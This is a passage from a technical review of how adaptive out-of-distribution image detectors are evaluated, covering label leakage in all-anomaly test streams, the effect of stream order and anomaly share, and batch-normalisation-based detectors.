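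Relying on FPR95 alone could also have led to the wrong choice about scaling the features to length 1. On the small benchmark, with LSUN as the anomalies, AdaODD had a slightly better FPR95 without the scaling, but its acceptance of normal images on the rerun dropped sharply. On ImageNet, FPR95 alone would have led to the right choice, since leaving the scaling out raised the average by 66.2 points. Raising κ always improved anomaly detection in the tests, and at κ = ∞ an image is classified as an anomaly if even one of its neighbours is a suspected anomaly. Anyone who tuned κ on an all-OOD stream by FPR95 alone would have no reason to stop raising it. Leakage can therefore enter through the researcher's choices even if the detector itself learns nothing improper.

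### Comparing detectors at the same rate of false alarms

The 54.32% and 15.97% figures come from different operating points. The frozen detector accepts 95% of normal images and the adapted one accepts 93.1%, so the second figure is not strictly an FPR95. Part of the improvement could come from AdaODD being stricter, which a frozen detector could also achieve with a higher threshold.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the frozen detector's results at 93.1%, but their figures allow an estimate. It assumes that, for each OOD dataset, the frozen detector's ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to reproduce its FPR95. The fourth column below shows how many anomalies the detector would accept if its threshold were raised until it accepted only as many normal images as AdaODD did on the rerun.

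| OOD dataset | ID accepted by AdaODD on the rerun | OOD accepted, frozen at 95% ID | OOD accepted, frozen at AdaODD's ID rate (estimate) | OOD accepted, AdaODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 93.5% | 59.1% | 54% | 4.5% |
| SUN | 92.7% | 69.5% | 63% | 18.7% |
| Places | 92.7% | 77.1% | 71% | 33.6% |
| Textures | 93.9% | 11.6% | 10% | 7.1% |
| Average | 93.1% | 54.3% | 49% | 16.0% |

Greater strictness thus accounts for about 5 of the 38 points. The exact number depends on the bell curves, but the conclusion requires only that flagging each additional percentage point of normal images catches no more anomalies than the one before. Under that assumption, the frozen detector's average must lie between 42% and 53%. To reach 16% by changing the threshold alone, it would have to flag roughly a third of all normal images.

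Textures is the exception. Adaptation improved the result there by only 4.4 points, and the stricter operating point would explain about two fifths of that gain.

The comparison is also slightly biased against AdaODD. Its 15.97% covers the whole stream, including the early part when the bank held few anomalies, whereas the 93.1% describes the detector at the end of the stream. By then it was probably accepting fewer than 16% of anomalies.

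So AdaODD had learned something about where these anomalies lie, and a moved threshold can't account for most of the gain. Whether the gain is worth its price depends on how many anomalies there are. Take 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are anomalies:

| | Frozen at 95% ID | Frozen at 93.1% ID (estimate) | AdaODD, already adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 9,900 normal inputs | 495 | 683 | 683 |
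| Anomalies caught, out of 100 | 46 | 51 | 84 |
| Share of alarms that are real anomalies | 8% | 7% | 11% |

Adaptation adds 188 false alarms and catches 38 more anomalies, or about five extra false alarms for each extra catch. A loss of only 1.9 points means 38% more false alarms. The adapted detector is still better if missing an anomaly is more than about five times as bad as raising a false alarm, which is probably true for most uses where people look for anomalies that occur at a rate of 1%.

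### What the rerun cannot show

The last column of that table gives results for a detector that adapted only to anomalies and then ran on a stream of almost entirely normal inputs. In real use, AdaODD would have to build its bank from a mostly normal stream.

In an all-OOD stream, every image that AdaODD stores in its memory bank as a suspected anomaly is one. With 1% anomalies and γ = 1.0, however, its initial predictions on those 10,000 inputs would flag 495 normal images and 46 anomalies, so over 90% of the vectors it stored with weight 10 would come from normal images. Each of these makes the detector more likely to flag similar normal images. A larger margin would keep some of them out, but even γ = 1.1 nearly doubles the FPR95 on ImageNet. Mathematical work on memory bank poisoning covers when such errors lead to more errors.

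The rerun does not measure the effect of wrongly labelled normal images, because it introduces normal images only after the bank is complete. It measures how much correctly labelled anomalies reduce the acceptance of normal data. In use, wrongly labelled normal data may reduce it more. Zhang and colleagues also tested shuffled mixtures on CIFAR-10 and found little change in FPR95, but those mixtures contained far more anomalies than one in a hundred.

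Another of their experiments gives an idea of how much correct labels can be worth. It is the log-ratio test, which compares an input's distances to anomalous and to normal examples:

score = (1/k) Σ distances to OOD neighbours − (1/k) Σ distances to ID neighbours,

with each distance multiplied by its weight. With true anomalies supplied in advance, its FPR95 ranged from 0.10% on SVHN to 2.82% on Textures (0.91% on average), against an average of 99.77% when the detector had to collect the anomalies itself.

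The gap between 0.91% and 99.77% does not measure the value of the labels. A random detector would have an FPR95 of 95%. This one did worse because it ranked nearly every pair of inputs in the wrong order. Bad pseudo-labels don't easily produce that, but the order in which the inputs are tested might. The first term of the score is zero while the collection of anomalies is empty, and adding anything to the collection can only raise scores. If the detector scores the ID data first, with an empty collection, and the anomalies afterwards, the anomalies score higher. Starting with an empty collection, which Zhang and colleagues blame for the result, could therefore account for much of the reversal.

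A fairer comparison includes only the detectors that work. On the same four datasets, the average FPR95 is 25.74% for the frozen nearest-neighbour detector, 7.17% for AdaODD, and 0.91% for the ratio test with true anomalies. AdaODD closes about three quarters of the gap between the other two without being given any labels. This may be because its guesses are good, or because "anomaly" is always the right guess in the stream it learned from. An all-OOD test can't show which explanation is correct.

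Zhang and colleagues conclude that label leakage "does not appear to be a significant concern" in their setting. The evidence supports this conclusion for the leak they describe, in which a model assigns the OOD label to whatever arrives, and the comparison at equal false alarms strengthens it beyond their own argument. The conclusion does not extend to leakage through the pseudo-labels, because the design of the stream guarantees that every suspected anomaly in the bank is a real one.

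### Choices in running the check

Anyone who repeats the experiment has to decide whether to let the detector keep learning during the rerun. A long rerun with learning switched on can hide the damage, as it did for the detector that averaged recent scores. Zhang and colleagues describe scoring the ID images with the enlarged memory bank, which they could have done with learning on or off.

Rerunning normal data can reveal lost accuracy even if the model keeps adapting during the rerun, as a test from a neighbouring field shows. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that adapt to corrupted photographs, such as noisy or blurred ones. They call these images OOD, although they show the same classes as the training data. After adapting a classifier to one type of corruption, they measured its accuracy on the clean ImageNet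 images while it continued to adapt. Tent, an older method that trains the network to make more confident predictions, lost some clean accuracy after each type. When the network was never reset between types, its accuracy fell to 0% on both clean and corrupted images after the first three types.

Their own method, EATA, skips the inputs on which the classifier is least certain and penalises changes to the weights that matter most for clean images. Its accuracy on clean images stayed close to the original throughout. A collapse like Tent's is obvious even with adaptation switched on, but a loss of two points might be missed. It is safest to save the detector's state after the anomalies and run normal data through two copies, one frozen to measure the damage and one still learning to see how long recovery takes.

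The next decision is which normal data to use. In the AdaODD experiment, the frozen version accepted 95.00% of the ID data in all four ImageNet runs, exactly the share used to set the threshold. This suggests that Zhang and colleagues reused the calibration images. Reusing them ensures that any change comes from the adaptation, because the same images go through the detector before and after. But it can't show whether the threshold was right to begin with. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that detectors calibrated on training data raised 1.94 times as many false alarms on test data as they were set to. At a nominal rate of 5%, the actual rate would be 9.7%, a larger error than any that adaptation caused in AdaODD.

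Reuse is even riskier if the calibration images can enter the memory bank, because each would then be matched to its own copy at distance zero. This barely changes a score averaged over 1,000 neighbours, but with k = 1 the image would get the highest possible score. Fresh images avoid both problems, and a researcher can keep the advantage of reuse by running the same fresh images through the original and adapted detectors. Sample size is rarely an obstacle, since with 10,000 images the standard error of a 95% acceptance rate is 0.22 points, small enough to detect a drop like AdaODD's.

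One rerun at the end of the test also gives little evidence about the effect of a longer stream. Three of the four ImageNet anomaly sets usually hold 10,000 images and Textures holds 5,640, according to the list in *AUTO*. AdaODD therefore added at most 10,000 heavily weighted vectors to 1.28 million ordinary ones. The decline could stop at 93.1% or continue with more anomalies. Rerunning frozen copies after 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 anomalies would help to show which. Niu and colleagues tested after every corruption type, so they could tell that Tent collapsed at the third.

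*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* uses a different procedure that comes close to repeated testing. It places bursts of one, two or three batches of pure anomalies between successive batches of normal images, all of them corrupted, and measures how accurately the classifier labels the normal ones. For UniEnt, a method that trains the network to be confident on suspected normal images and uncertain on suspected anomalies, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 34.1% and 32.5% as the bursts grew longer. One version of another method, SAR, stayed at 31.4% at every burst length. The bursts did only mild damage, but the normal batches between them gave the methods a chance to recover.

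Finally, a single acceptance rate describes only one threshold. Scoring ID and OOD inputs with the same frozen copy of the adapted detector and reporting the whole curve would give a proper FPR95 and an AUROC that doesn't mix two scoring rules. The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of method. In *A Closer Look*, UniEnt labelled 84.65% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly at the threshold best for those images, but such thresholds accepted nearly all the anomalies. At the threshold that best balanced accuracy on normal images against rejection of anomalies, it labelled 65.22% of normal images correctly and rejected 89.54% of the anomalies.

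*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) plots the share of normal ImageNet photographs wrongly rejected at several thresholds. Its detector, InterNeg, compares a photograph with the names of the ID classes and with a large set of unrelated "negative" words. The score is the class names' share of the total similarity. During the test, InterNeg turns photographs it confidently rejects into extra negative entries. Each new entry lowers the score of every photograph, including normal ones, until the list reaches its maximum length. A detector built this way is an obvious candidate for a before-and-after rerun, but the plot is meant to compare ways of choosing the negative words.

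### Who else checks

No later paper appears to have adopted ID reevaluation under that name. Testing on normal data during or after adaptation is fairly common, and Niu and colleagues did it before AdaODD. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) extends EATA and includes more tests of forgetting. But these papers nearly always measure classification accuracy, which is whether the network still gives a normal image the right class, and not whether the detector would have accepted the image as normal.

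Classification accuracy and anomaly detection can both suffer at once. When *AUTO* trained a CIFAR-100 network only on suspected anomalies, FPR95 improved from 83.53% to 60.26%, but classification accuracy on normal images dropped from 77.51% to 65.92%. Adding stored normal images to the training brought accuracy back to 77.55% and lowered FPR95 to 12.54%. In this case, the drop in accuracy was a useful warning even though half the stream was normal.

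Classification accuracy can also hold steady while detection fails. In another experiment, *AUTO* used corrupted CIFAR-100 images as the normal data and scenes from Places365 as the anomalies. The unadapted network labelled 20.49% of the corrupted images correctly and the adapted one 19.91%, but the adapted network's AUROC was 0.032 and its FPR95 was 100%. It rated nearly every anomaly as more normal than nearly every normal image, having apparently learned to treat the corrupted images as the anomalies. Classification accuracy alone would not have revealed this failure, but counting how many normal images the detector still accepted very likely would have.

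## Experiments that change the mix and order of the test stream

Rerunning normal data tests a detector only after it has finished learning. To find out what the detector would have learned from a stream that contained normal data all along, or from the same inputs in another order, researchers have to change the stream. In the most striking case, reordering the same images cut a detector's error rate by more than two thirds.

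### AdaODD on three other streams

Zhang and colleagues accept that the usual protocol may not match deployment, so they also ran AdaODD on three other streams, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. In the first, the detector went through four OOD datasets in sequence and kept its memory bank throughout. In the second, the four datasets were shuffled together. In the third, the only stream that contained normal data, they shuffled each OOD dataset with the CIFAR-10 validation images. The figures are FPR95 in percent.

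| Stream | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen nearest-neighbour detector | 24.53 | 25.29 | 25.55 | 27.57 | 25.74 |
| AdaODD, one OOD dataset at a time | 2.17 | 5.80 | 4.90 | 15.82 | 7.17 |
| AdaODD, four OOD datasets in sequence | 2.17 | 5.37 | 2.10 | 3.83 | 3.37 |
| AdaODD, four OOD datasets mixed | 1.13 | 5.17 | 2.59 | 5.69 | 3.65 |
| AdaODD, one OOD dataset mixed with ID data | 2.32 | 5.48 | 4.87 | 14.97 | 6.91 |

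SVHN comes first in the sequence, so its result doesn't change. By the time Textures arrives, the bank holds suspected anomalies from three other datasets, and FPR95 on Textures falls from 15.82% to 3.83%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AdaODD can use anomalies of one kind to detect anomalies of another kind.

The detector might also just have become stricter. A stored anomaly with weight 5 usually lowers the score of any nearby image, including normal ones, and this doesn't hurt the results when the stream contains only anomalies. Rerunning the normal data after the whole sequence would have helped separate the two explanations, but each reported rerun follows a single OOD dataset.

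For the stream with normal data, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on the CIFAR-10 training images, so that the normal images in the stream would be new to the detector. The usual protocol sets the threshold on ID images that don't appear in the stream. If they did appear, the researcher would have fitted the threshold to test images while knowing that they are normal.

A threshold that accepts 95% of the training images will reject more than 5% of new normal images, because training images tend to score higher. The main reason is probably that the network was fitted to them. Each training image also has a copy of itself in the bank, which reduces its average distance by at least 2% when k = 50, unless the researcher excludes self-matches.

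A stricter threshold also catches more anomalies, which could hide any harm caused by normal images that AdaODD wrongly stored. Zhang and colleagues don't give the false alarm rate for this stream, so the small improvement from 7.17% to 6.91% is weak evidence that the normal data did no harm.

Their test with noisy normal images raises a similar doubt. They added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and mixed these with the OOD datasets, and FPR95 barely changed even at the highest noise level (15.78% on Textures, compared with 15.82% without noise). If they had reset the threshold to accept 95% of the noisy images, FPR95 should have risen clearly. The flat result suggests that they kept the threshold set on clean images, in which case the detector could have rejected many noisy normal images without changing the reported FPR95.

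The shuffled streams also contained many anomalies. If Zhang and colleagues used the full standard test sets, anomalies made up 36% of the Textures stream and 72% of the SVHN stream. Even for the frozen detector, 89% of the images flagged in the Textures stream and 98% of those flagged in the SVHN stream would then be anomalies. If anomalies made up 1% of the stream, only 13% of the flagged images would be anomalies. AdaODD's selection margin would keep some of the errors out of the bank, but these streams hardly tested it.

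### All the normal data first, or all the anomalies first

Shuffling is only one way to combine normal data and anomalies. Fu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPScope*, also tried the two extreme orders. Their detector uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. For each photograph, it computes

score = p₁ × p₂ / p₀.

Here p₁ is the probability of the photograph's best-matching ID class, considering only the ID classes. The second factor, p₂, is the ID class names' share of the total similarity when the detector also compares the photograph with 10,000 other nouns. The divisor p₀ is that best-matching class's share of all counts in a histogram, which records how often each ID class has been the best match so far. Every count starts at 1.

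The detector adapts by adding every photograph to the histogram, whether or not it flags it as an anomaly, so it needs no pseudo-labels. Anomalies that look normal to CLIP often match the same few classes. As the counts of those classes rise, later photographs that match them get lower scores.

CLIPScope's performance depends heavily on this divisor. With ImageNet as the normal data, dividing p₁ × p₂ by p₀ lowers the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 35.4% to 20.9%. Dividing p₁ alone by p₀ lowers it from 61.6% to 22.2%.

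Fu and colleagues justify the divisor with a lemma that the anomalies are spread over the classes in proportion to all inputs. The proof works only if anomalies make up the same share of every class, and in their own data this share varies a lot. The divisor may work for a simpler reason. The ImageNet validation set contains exactly 50 images of each class, so a class that is predicted far more often than the others has probably attracted anomalies. In deployment, it might just be a common class. If this explanation is right, the balance of the normal data would leak label information even in a perfectly shuffled stream.

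Fu and colleagues partly tested this by drawing the normal images from only 10, 20 or 100 ImageNet classes while the detector still used all 1,000 class names. AUROC fell only modestly, from 0.960 to between 0.933 and 0.949.

For the main order test, they ran CLIPScope on five random shuffles, then with all the ID data first, and finally with all the anomalies first. *TINS* later repeated the two extreme orders with its own detector and with InterNeg, the detector that turns rejected photographs into extra negative entries. It also lists NegLabel, a frozen detector that compares photographs with a fixed set of negative words. NegLabel has only one result because order cannot affect its scores, which makes it a useful control. These are the average FPR95 values on the same four OOD datasets:

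| Detector | Random order | ID data first | Anomalies first |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel (frozen) | 25.40% | 25.40% | 25.40% |
| CLIPScope | 20.88% | 22.88% | 18.88% |
| InterNeg | 14.04% | 4.08% | 9.11% |
| TINS | 6.72% | 3.55% | 5.57% |

CLIPScope does best when the anomalies come first, because the histogram then reflects where anomalies land without normal images diluting it. Suppose there are 50,000 normal images spread evenly over 1,000 classes, and 10,000 anomalies, 500 of which match the same class. If the anomalies come first, that class has 501 of 11,000 counts once they have all arrived. Its share is then 4.6%, 46 times its starting share, so another anomaly in that class scores 46 times lower than it would have at the start. If the normal images come first, the class has 551 of 61,000 counts at the end, and the score is only nine times lower.

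Normal images of that class also score lower when they arrive after the anomalies. But there are only 50 of them in 50,000, and FPR95 ignores the lowest-scoring 5% of normal images, so a detector could reject every normal image of several classes without any visible effect on FPR95.

InterNeg and TINS do best in the opposite order, with the ID data first. InterNeg's FPR95 falls from 14.04% to 4.08%. At least part of that drop probably comes from how InterNeg computes its score. The score is the class names' share of the total similarity, so it falls as the list of negative entries grows. If most entries come from anomalies, the list is still short when InterNeg scores the normal images and long by the time it scores most of the anomalies.

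For example, suppose a normal photograph has a similarity of 9 to the class names and 1 to the negative entries, so it scores 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. An anomaly has similarities of 9.2 and 0.8 and scores 0.92, although it should score lower than the normal photograph. If InterNeg instead scores the anomaly after the list of negative entries has doubled in length, and the new entries match the anomaly as well as the old ones did, its score falls to 9.2/(9.2 + 1.6) = 0.85. The order is now right, but only because the two photographs were scored with lists of different lengths. With the longer list for both, the normal photograph would score 9/(9 + 2) = 0.82 and the order would be wrong again.

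When the anomalies come first, this effect works against InterNeg, because it scores the earliest anomalies with the shortest list. FPR95 still improves from 14.04% to 9.11%. While only anomalies are arriving, every suspected anomaly is real, so the list fills up without any normal photographs. The 4.9-point improvement is therefore a rough, and probably low, estimate of how much InterNeg gains from a run of only anomalies.

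TINS averages its score over several groups of negative entries and adjusts for the size of each group to stop scores from falling as the list grows. If falling scores explain much of InterNeg's gain with the ID data first, TINS should gain less in that order, and its FPR95 does drop by less (47%, compared with 71% for InterNeg). Scoring both sets of images with one saved copy of each detector would be a more direct test.

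The order also strongly affects how much better TINS appears to be than InterNeg. The gap is 7.3 points in random order, 3.5 with the anomalies first and 0.5 with the ID data first. *TINS* concludes that its method is robust because it wins in every order, but that holds for the ranking and not for the size of the gap.

TINS did worse when it was tested on the four OOD datasets in sequence without a reset between them, the opposite of AdaODD's result. Average FPR95 ranged from 7.54% to 10.40% across four sequences, compared with 6.72% when TINS was reset before each dataset. FPR95 on Textures was 10.09% when it came first and 22.84% when it came last.

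One reason may be that TINS keeps at most 2,000 learned entries, so those from earlier datasets can crowd out more useful ones, whereas AdaODD's bank has no limit. TINS does have a buffer that periodically brings back discarded entries, and without it the average over the four sequences rises from 9.60% to 14.11%. Zhang and colleagues also tested their sequence without normal data, so AdaODD could improve just by getting stricter.

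### Why reshuffling does not test order

Xu and colleagues, who built InterNeg, shuffled the stream with five random seeds and found that AUROC on the four usual OOD datasets had a standard deviation of 0.05 points (on a scale of 0 to 100). They describe this as "strong insensitivity to ordering effects", but the runs in *TINS* contradict that. InterNeg's AUROC on the same datasets was 97.43 in random order, 97.86 with the anomalies first and 99.02 with the ID data first. The 1.59-point difference between random order and ID data first is about 32 times the standard deviation.

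Both results can be right because random shuffles of a long stream are nearly identical in the ways that affect an adaptive detector. When half the stream is anomalies, a stretch of 1,000 inputs usually contains 470 to 530 of them. In a stream of 10,000 inputs, the longest run of anomalies is typically about a dozen. No practical number of seeds will produce a run of thousands, so changing the seed measures how much the result varies within one kind of stream.

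On a harder benchmark, where the anomalies resemble the normal data, the five seeds gave AUROCs from 81.50 to 82.59, with a standard deviation of 0.46. TINS beats InterNeg there by 82.65 to 82.20, a difference of about one standard deviation, so a single run of each is weak evidence of which is better. On the four usual datasets, *TINS* reports an FPR95 of 6.80% ± 0.09 across its own three seeds, whereas putting the ID data first changed the result by more than 3 points.

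### Changing the share of anomalies

A shuffled stream can still contain far more anomalies than a deployed detector would meet, and half is a common choice. *AUTO* tests its detector on a stream that is 50% normal, one image at a time. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, FPR95 was 11.85%, compared with 71.33% for the best frozen detector that had not trained on example outliers. Classification accuracy on normal images stayed about the same (77.90% and 77.51%). Large gains are therefore possible without an all-OOD stream, at least when half the images are anomalies.

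*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* argues that a fixed share of anomalies is unrealistic, since the share can change over time and whole batches may be anomalous. It tests classifiers that adapt to corrupted ImageNet photographs when the stream also contains similarly corrupted photographs of unknown objects. In one experiment, anomalies make up 25%, 50% or 75% of every batch. The other experiment is the burst test described earlier, in which each batch is either all normal or all anomalous.

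The paper concludes that existing methods are very sensitive to the share of anomalies within a batch but largely insensitive to bursts. But the two experiments cover different ranges. With one to three batches of anomalies per normal batch, anomalies make up 50% to 75% of the stream, whereas the other experiment starts at 25%. A fairer comparison uses only the 50% and 75% results:

| Method | Accuracy on normal images, mixed batches (50% → 75%) | Accuracy on normal images, pure batches (50% → 75%) | AUROC at 75%, mixed batches | AUROC at 75%, pure batches |
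|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 5.6% → 4.0% | 5.7% → 4.8% | 0.392 | 0.345 |
| UniEnt | 35.5% → 32.4% | 35.7% → 32.5% | 0.536 | 0.506 |
| OSTTA | 38.3% → 35.0% | 37.8% → 35.1% | 0.419 | 0.388 |
| SAR, batch normalisation | 26.3% → 18.4% | 13.9% → 19.2% | 0.438 | 0.367 |
| SAR, group normalisation | 30.2% → 28.7% | 31.4% → 31.4% | 0.529 | 0.476 |

(OSTTA skips images on which the classifier becomes less confident after an update. SAR skips uncertain images and those that would cause unstable updates. The two versions of SAR use networks that rescale their internal signals in different ways.)

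UniEnt loses about three points of accuracy whether batches are pure or mixed, and OSTTA loses nearly as much in pure batches as in mixed ones. For both methods, the share of anomalies seems to matter more for accuracy than whether they arrive in bursts. Only SAR clearly depends on the arrangement, and its version with batch normalisation gives erratic results.

Detection is worse in bursts, with all five AUROCs lower when the batches are pure, even at the same overall share of 75%. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the model became more confident about images of unknown objects during bursts. In bursts two batches long, its average loss on anomalies fell slightly with each update. A pure stretch of anomalies therefore helps a detector that learns to reject the images it receives, but can harm one that learns to be confident about them.

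These AUROCs are all close to chance or below it, so the methods were hardly detecting anything. SAR did better with a vision transformer, where its AUROC was 0.69, 0.69 and 0.71 as the share of anomalies rose from 25% to 75%. The reported AUROCs of several methods improved as the share rose, including UniEnt's, which went from 0.472 to 0.536, although the paper says that every detection measure gets worse.

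Anomalies made up at least 25% of each of these streams. *TINS* also tested much lower shares. It used the same 10,000 scene photographs from the SUN dataset as anomalies throughout and varied the number of normal images, taken from the ImageNet training set, from 200 to 500,000.

| Anomalies in the stream | FPR95, TINS |
|---|---|
| 98% | 2.25% |
| 91% | 2.18% |
| 83% | 2.13% |
| 50% | 2.47% |
| 17% | 2.65% |
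| 9% | 3.48% |
| 2% | 12.22% |

TINS's FPR95 barely changes until anomalies become rare, then more than triples as their share of the test stream falls from 9% to 2%. InterNeg's rises from 3.80% to 15.66% over the same range. The frozen NegLabel had an FPR95 of 20.53% on the usual SUN test, so both adaptive detectors still beat it, but InterNeg's advantage shrinks from about 17 points to 5. *TINS* calls its method robust to changes in the test composition, which fits every row except the last, the one closest to ordinary use.

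Every row has the same number of anomalies for the detector to learn from, so the harm comes from the added normal images. If 1% of the 500,000 normal images scored low enough to count as suspects, 5,000 of them would be candidates, along with the anomalies, for the 2,000 places in the bank. TINS tries to filter out entries that resemble the ID classes, but an unusual normal photograph may get through.

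Xu and colleagues went further, to 1,000 normal images per anomaly, and report that InterNeg beat another adaptive detector, AdaNeg, at every ratio. However, their two streams with the rarest anomalies contained only ten anomalies each, so a single missed anomaly changes FPR95 by ten points, and a detector can't learn much from so few examples. At the other extreme, they used 1,000 anomalies and ten normal images, so the threshold depended on whichever normal image scored lowest. Keeping the number of anomalies large, as *TINS* did, gives more reliable results but requires a very large number of normal images.

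Fu and colleagues kept the number of anomalies at 1,600 and varied the number of normal images from 200 to 12,800. CLIPScope's average FPR95 was 22.4% with the fewest normal images and stayed between 17.7% and 18.7% otherwise. This suggests that the share of anomalies hardly matters to CLIPScope, unless all the anomalies came first. The results are close to those for that order, which Fu and colleagues used in at least one of their other side experiments. If they also used it here, CLIPScope had scored every anomaly before the first normal image arrived, and adding normal images could change only the threshold.

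Another experiment varied the length of a stream that was half in-distribution and half OOD. FPR95 was 25.5% with 200 images and levelled off at around 18% to 19% once the stream had about 2,400. A short test can therefore underestimate how well an adaptive detector performs, just as a long all-OOD test can overestimate it.

### Testing on a fixed set while the detector learns

In all of these experiments, the detector learns from the stream, and the researcher measures its performance using the scores it gives to the same stream along the way. Changing the stream therefore changes both what the detector learns and how it is tested. A design called Iterative Deployment Exposure separates learning from testing. The detector adapts on one stream, and after each step the researcher tests it on a separate, fixed set of normal data and anomalies. The area under the resulting curve of error against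 time summarises the whole run.

The detector must not learn from the fixed set. After each step, the researcher can save a copy of the detector, switch off learning in the copy, and use it to score the whole set. At each point on the curve, a single scoring rule then produces all the scores, so FPR95 and AUROC have their usual meanings.

This design removes the spurious gains of several constructed detectors described earlier. A detector that rejects everything gives every test input the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The detector whose scores fall over time also gets 0.5, because its clock doesn't advance during the test. The detector that averages the last 400 scores no longer benefits from a pure stream. If the researcher adds each test input separately to the same stored scores, the averages differ only by that input, and AUROC returns to 0.556, the same as for a frozen detector. Moving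 only the threshold doesn't change a detector's AUROC in either design, so the researcher also has to report how much normal data the detector rejects.

Detectors that learn quickly score better on area under the curve. Suppose one detector has errors of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% at five equally spaced tests, and another has 50%, 45%, 35%, 15% and 5%. The second is better at the end, but its average error is 30%, compared with 20% for the first. The better choice depends on how long the system will run. The curve itself is worth publishing because an average can hide a collapse. For example, errors of 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 60% also average 20%.

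Compared with ID reevaluation, this design adds anomalies to the check and repeats it throughout the run. But the researcher still has to choose the stream that the detector learns from. If that stream contains only anomalies, every suspected anomaly will be a real one, and the detector may do well on the fixed test set because it learned from labels it would not have had in use. Preventing this requires a realistic stream, because the fixed test set only removes errors in how the researcher measures the result.

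### Which stream is realistic?

Zhang and colleagues defend the all-OOD stream as the field's standard practice. Results for an adaptive detector tested this way can go in the same table as those for earlier frozen detectors. Zhang and colleagues also say that a shuffled stream of normal data and anomalies is more practical, since a deployed detector will encounter both.

The argument from comparability applies only to earlier adaptive detectors that were tested on an all-OOD stream. Order and mixture don't affect a frozen detector's scores, so its published FPR95 holds, apart from sampling error, for every stream made from the same data. Researchers can compare that figure just as well with an adaptive detector's result on a shuffled stream. *TINS*, for example, sets a single NegLabel result beside the results for both extreme orders.

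It also has some value as a best case, since a detector that fails to improve when every suspected anomaly is real is unlikely to improve in a harder stream. But it is a poor estimate of performance in almost any real deployment.

Researchers agree less about what should replace it. Fu and colleagues consider random order the most likely in practice, because nobody knows in advance where the anomalies will be. But their positions can be unknown without being random. For example, a camera pointed at something unfamiliar will usually keep recording it for a while. *A Closer Look* includes bursts for this reason, and *TINS* changes the kind of anomaly partway through because the kind a system encounters may change suddenly.

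The right test stream depends on where the inputs come from. If thousands of unrelated people upload photographs to a service, a shuffled stream with a small share of anomalies is a reasonable model. A test for a sorting machine or a driverless car needs long stretches of normal data with occasional bursts of anomalies, and must continue after each burst to show how the detector treats the normal inputs that follow.

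## Experiments on detectors that score a whole batch at once

A detector that scores each input using the others in its batch can benefit from label leakage, even if it retains no information between batches. Researchers often test such detectors on batches that are either all normal or all anomalous, so the rest of the batch provides evidence about each input's label. In one such test, increasing the batch size from 1 to 256 images raised a network's AUROC from 0.649 to 1.000.

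### Batch normalisation and its two modes

Batch normalisation is a common layer in neural networks that rescales the features passing through it. For each feature z, it computes

output = γ × (z − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β.

The network learns γ and β during training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In training mode, the mean and variance come from the current batch. In evaluation mode, they are averages that the layer accumulated over the training data. Deployed networks normally run in evaluation mode, where the other inputs in the batch don't affect how an input is normalized.

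Suppose a feature had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training data, and a new input has the value 11. Leaving out γ, β and ε, evaluation mode always turns this into (11 − 1)/2 = 5. In training mode, the result depends on the rest of the batch:

| The other nine inputs | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Output for the input at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
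| Four at 11, five at 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

*Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization* (2023) builds a detector on batch normalisation, which centres the normal data around zero and leaves anomalies further out. This works if most of the batch is normal. In a batch of only anomalies, the anomalies themselves would be at the centre and so would look less unusual.

### A detector that compares the two modes

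In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, Song, Song and Ermon (2019) found that pure batches can also have the opposite effect and make anomalies easier to detect. They worked with generative models, which estimate how probable an image is. Such models trained on CIFAR-10 rate SVHN's house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images, even though the house numbers are the anomalies.

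The usual unit is bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. These are the results for RealNVP, a model that computes exact probabilities by turning images into random noise through reversible steps:

| Training data | Test images | Evaluation mode | Training mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fashion MNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
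| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.74 | 9.47 |

Switching to batch statistics barely changes the likelihood of normal images but greatly lowers that of anomalies. Song and colleagues turned this difference into a score for single images. They place the test image in a batch with other test images and some training images, where r is the share of test images. They then compute the image's average log-likelihood at r = 0.1 and r = 0.9. A larger difference between the two indicates a more anomalous image. With batches of 64, the size they used elsewhere, a batch would contain about 6 test images at r = 0.1 and 58 at r = 0.9.

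The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. The "unusual likelihood" score flags images whose likelihood is unusually high or low and needs only one test image at a time. The PixelCNN++ model predicts an image pixel by pixel. The last column comes from an appendix in which the two ratios are close to 0 and 0.15.

| Model | Anomalies | Plain likelihood | Unusual likelihood | Ratios 0.1 and 0.9 | Ratios 0 and 0.15 |
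|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | SVHN | 0.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| RealNVP | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| RealNVP | LSUN | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| PixelCNN++ | SVHN | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| PixelCNN++ | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| PixelCNN++ | LSUN | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

On Fashion MNIST, the new score reached at least 0.97 against every set of anomalies, including rotated clothing and Japanese characters.

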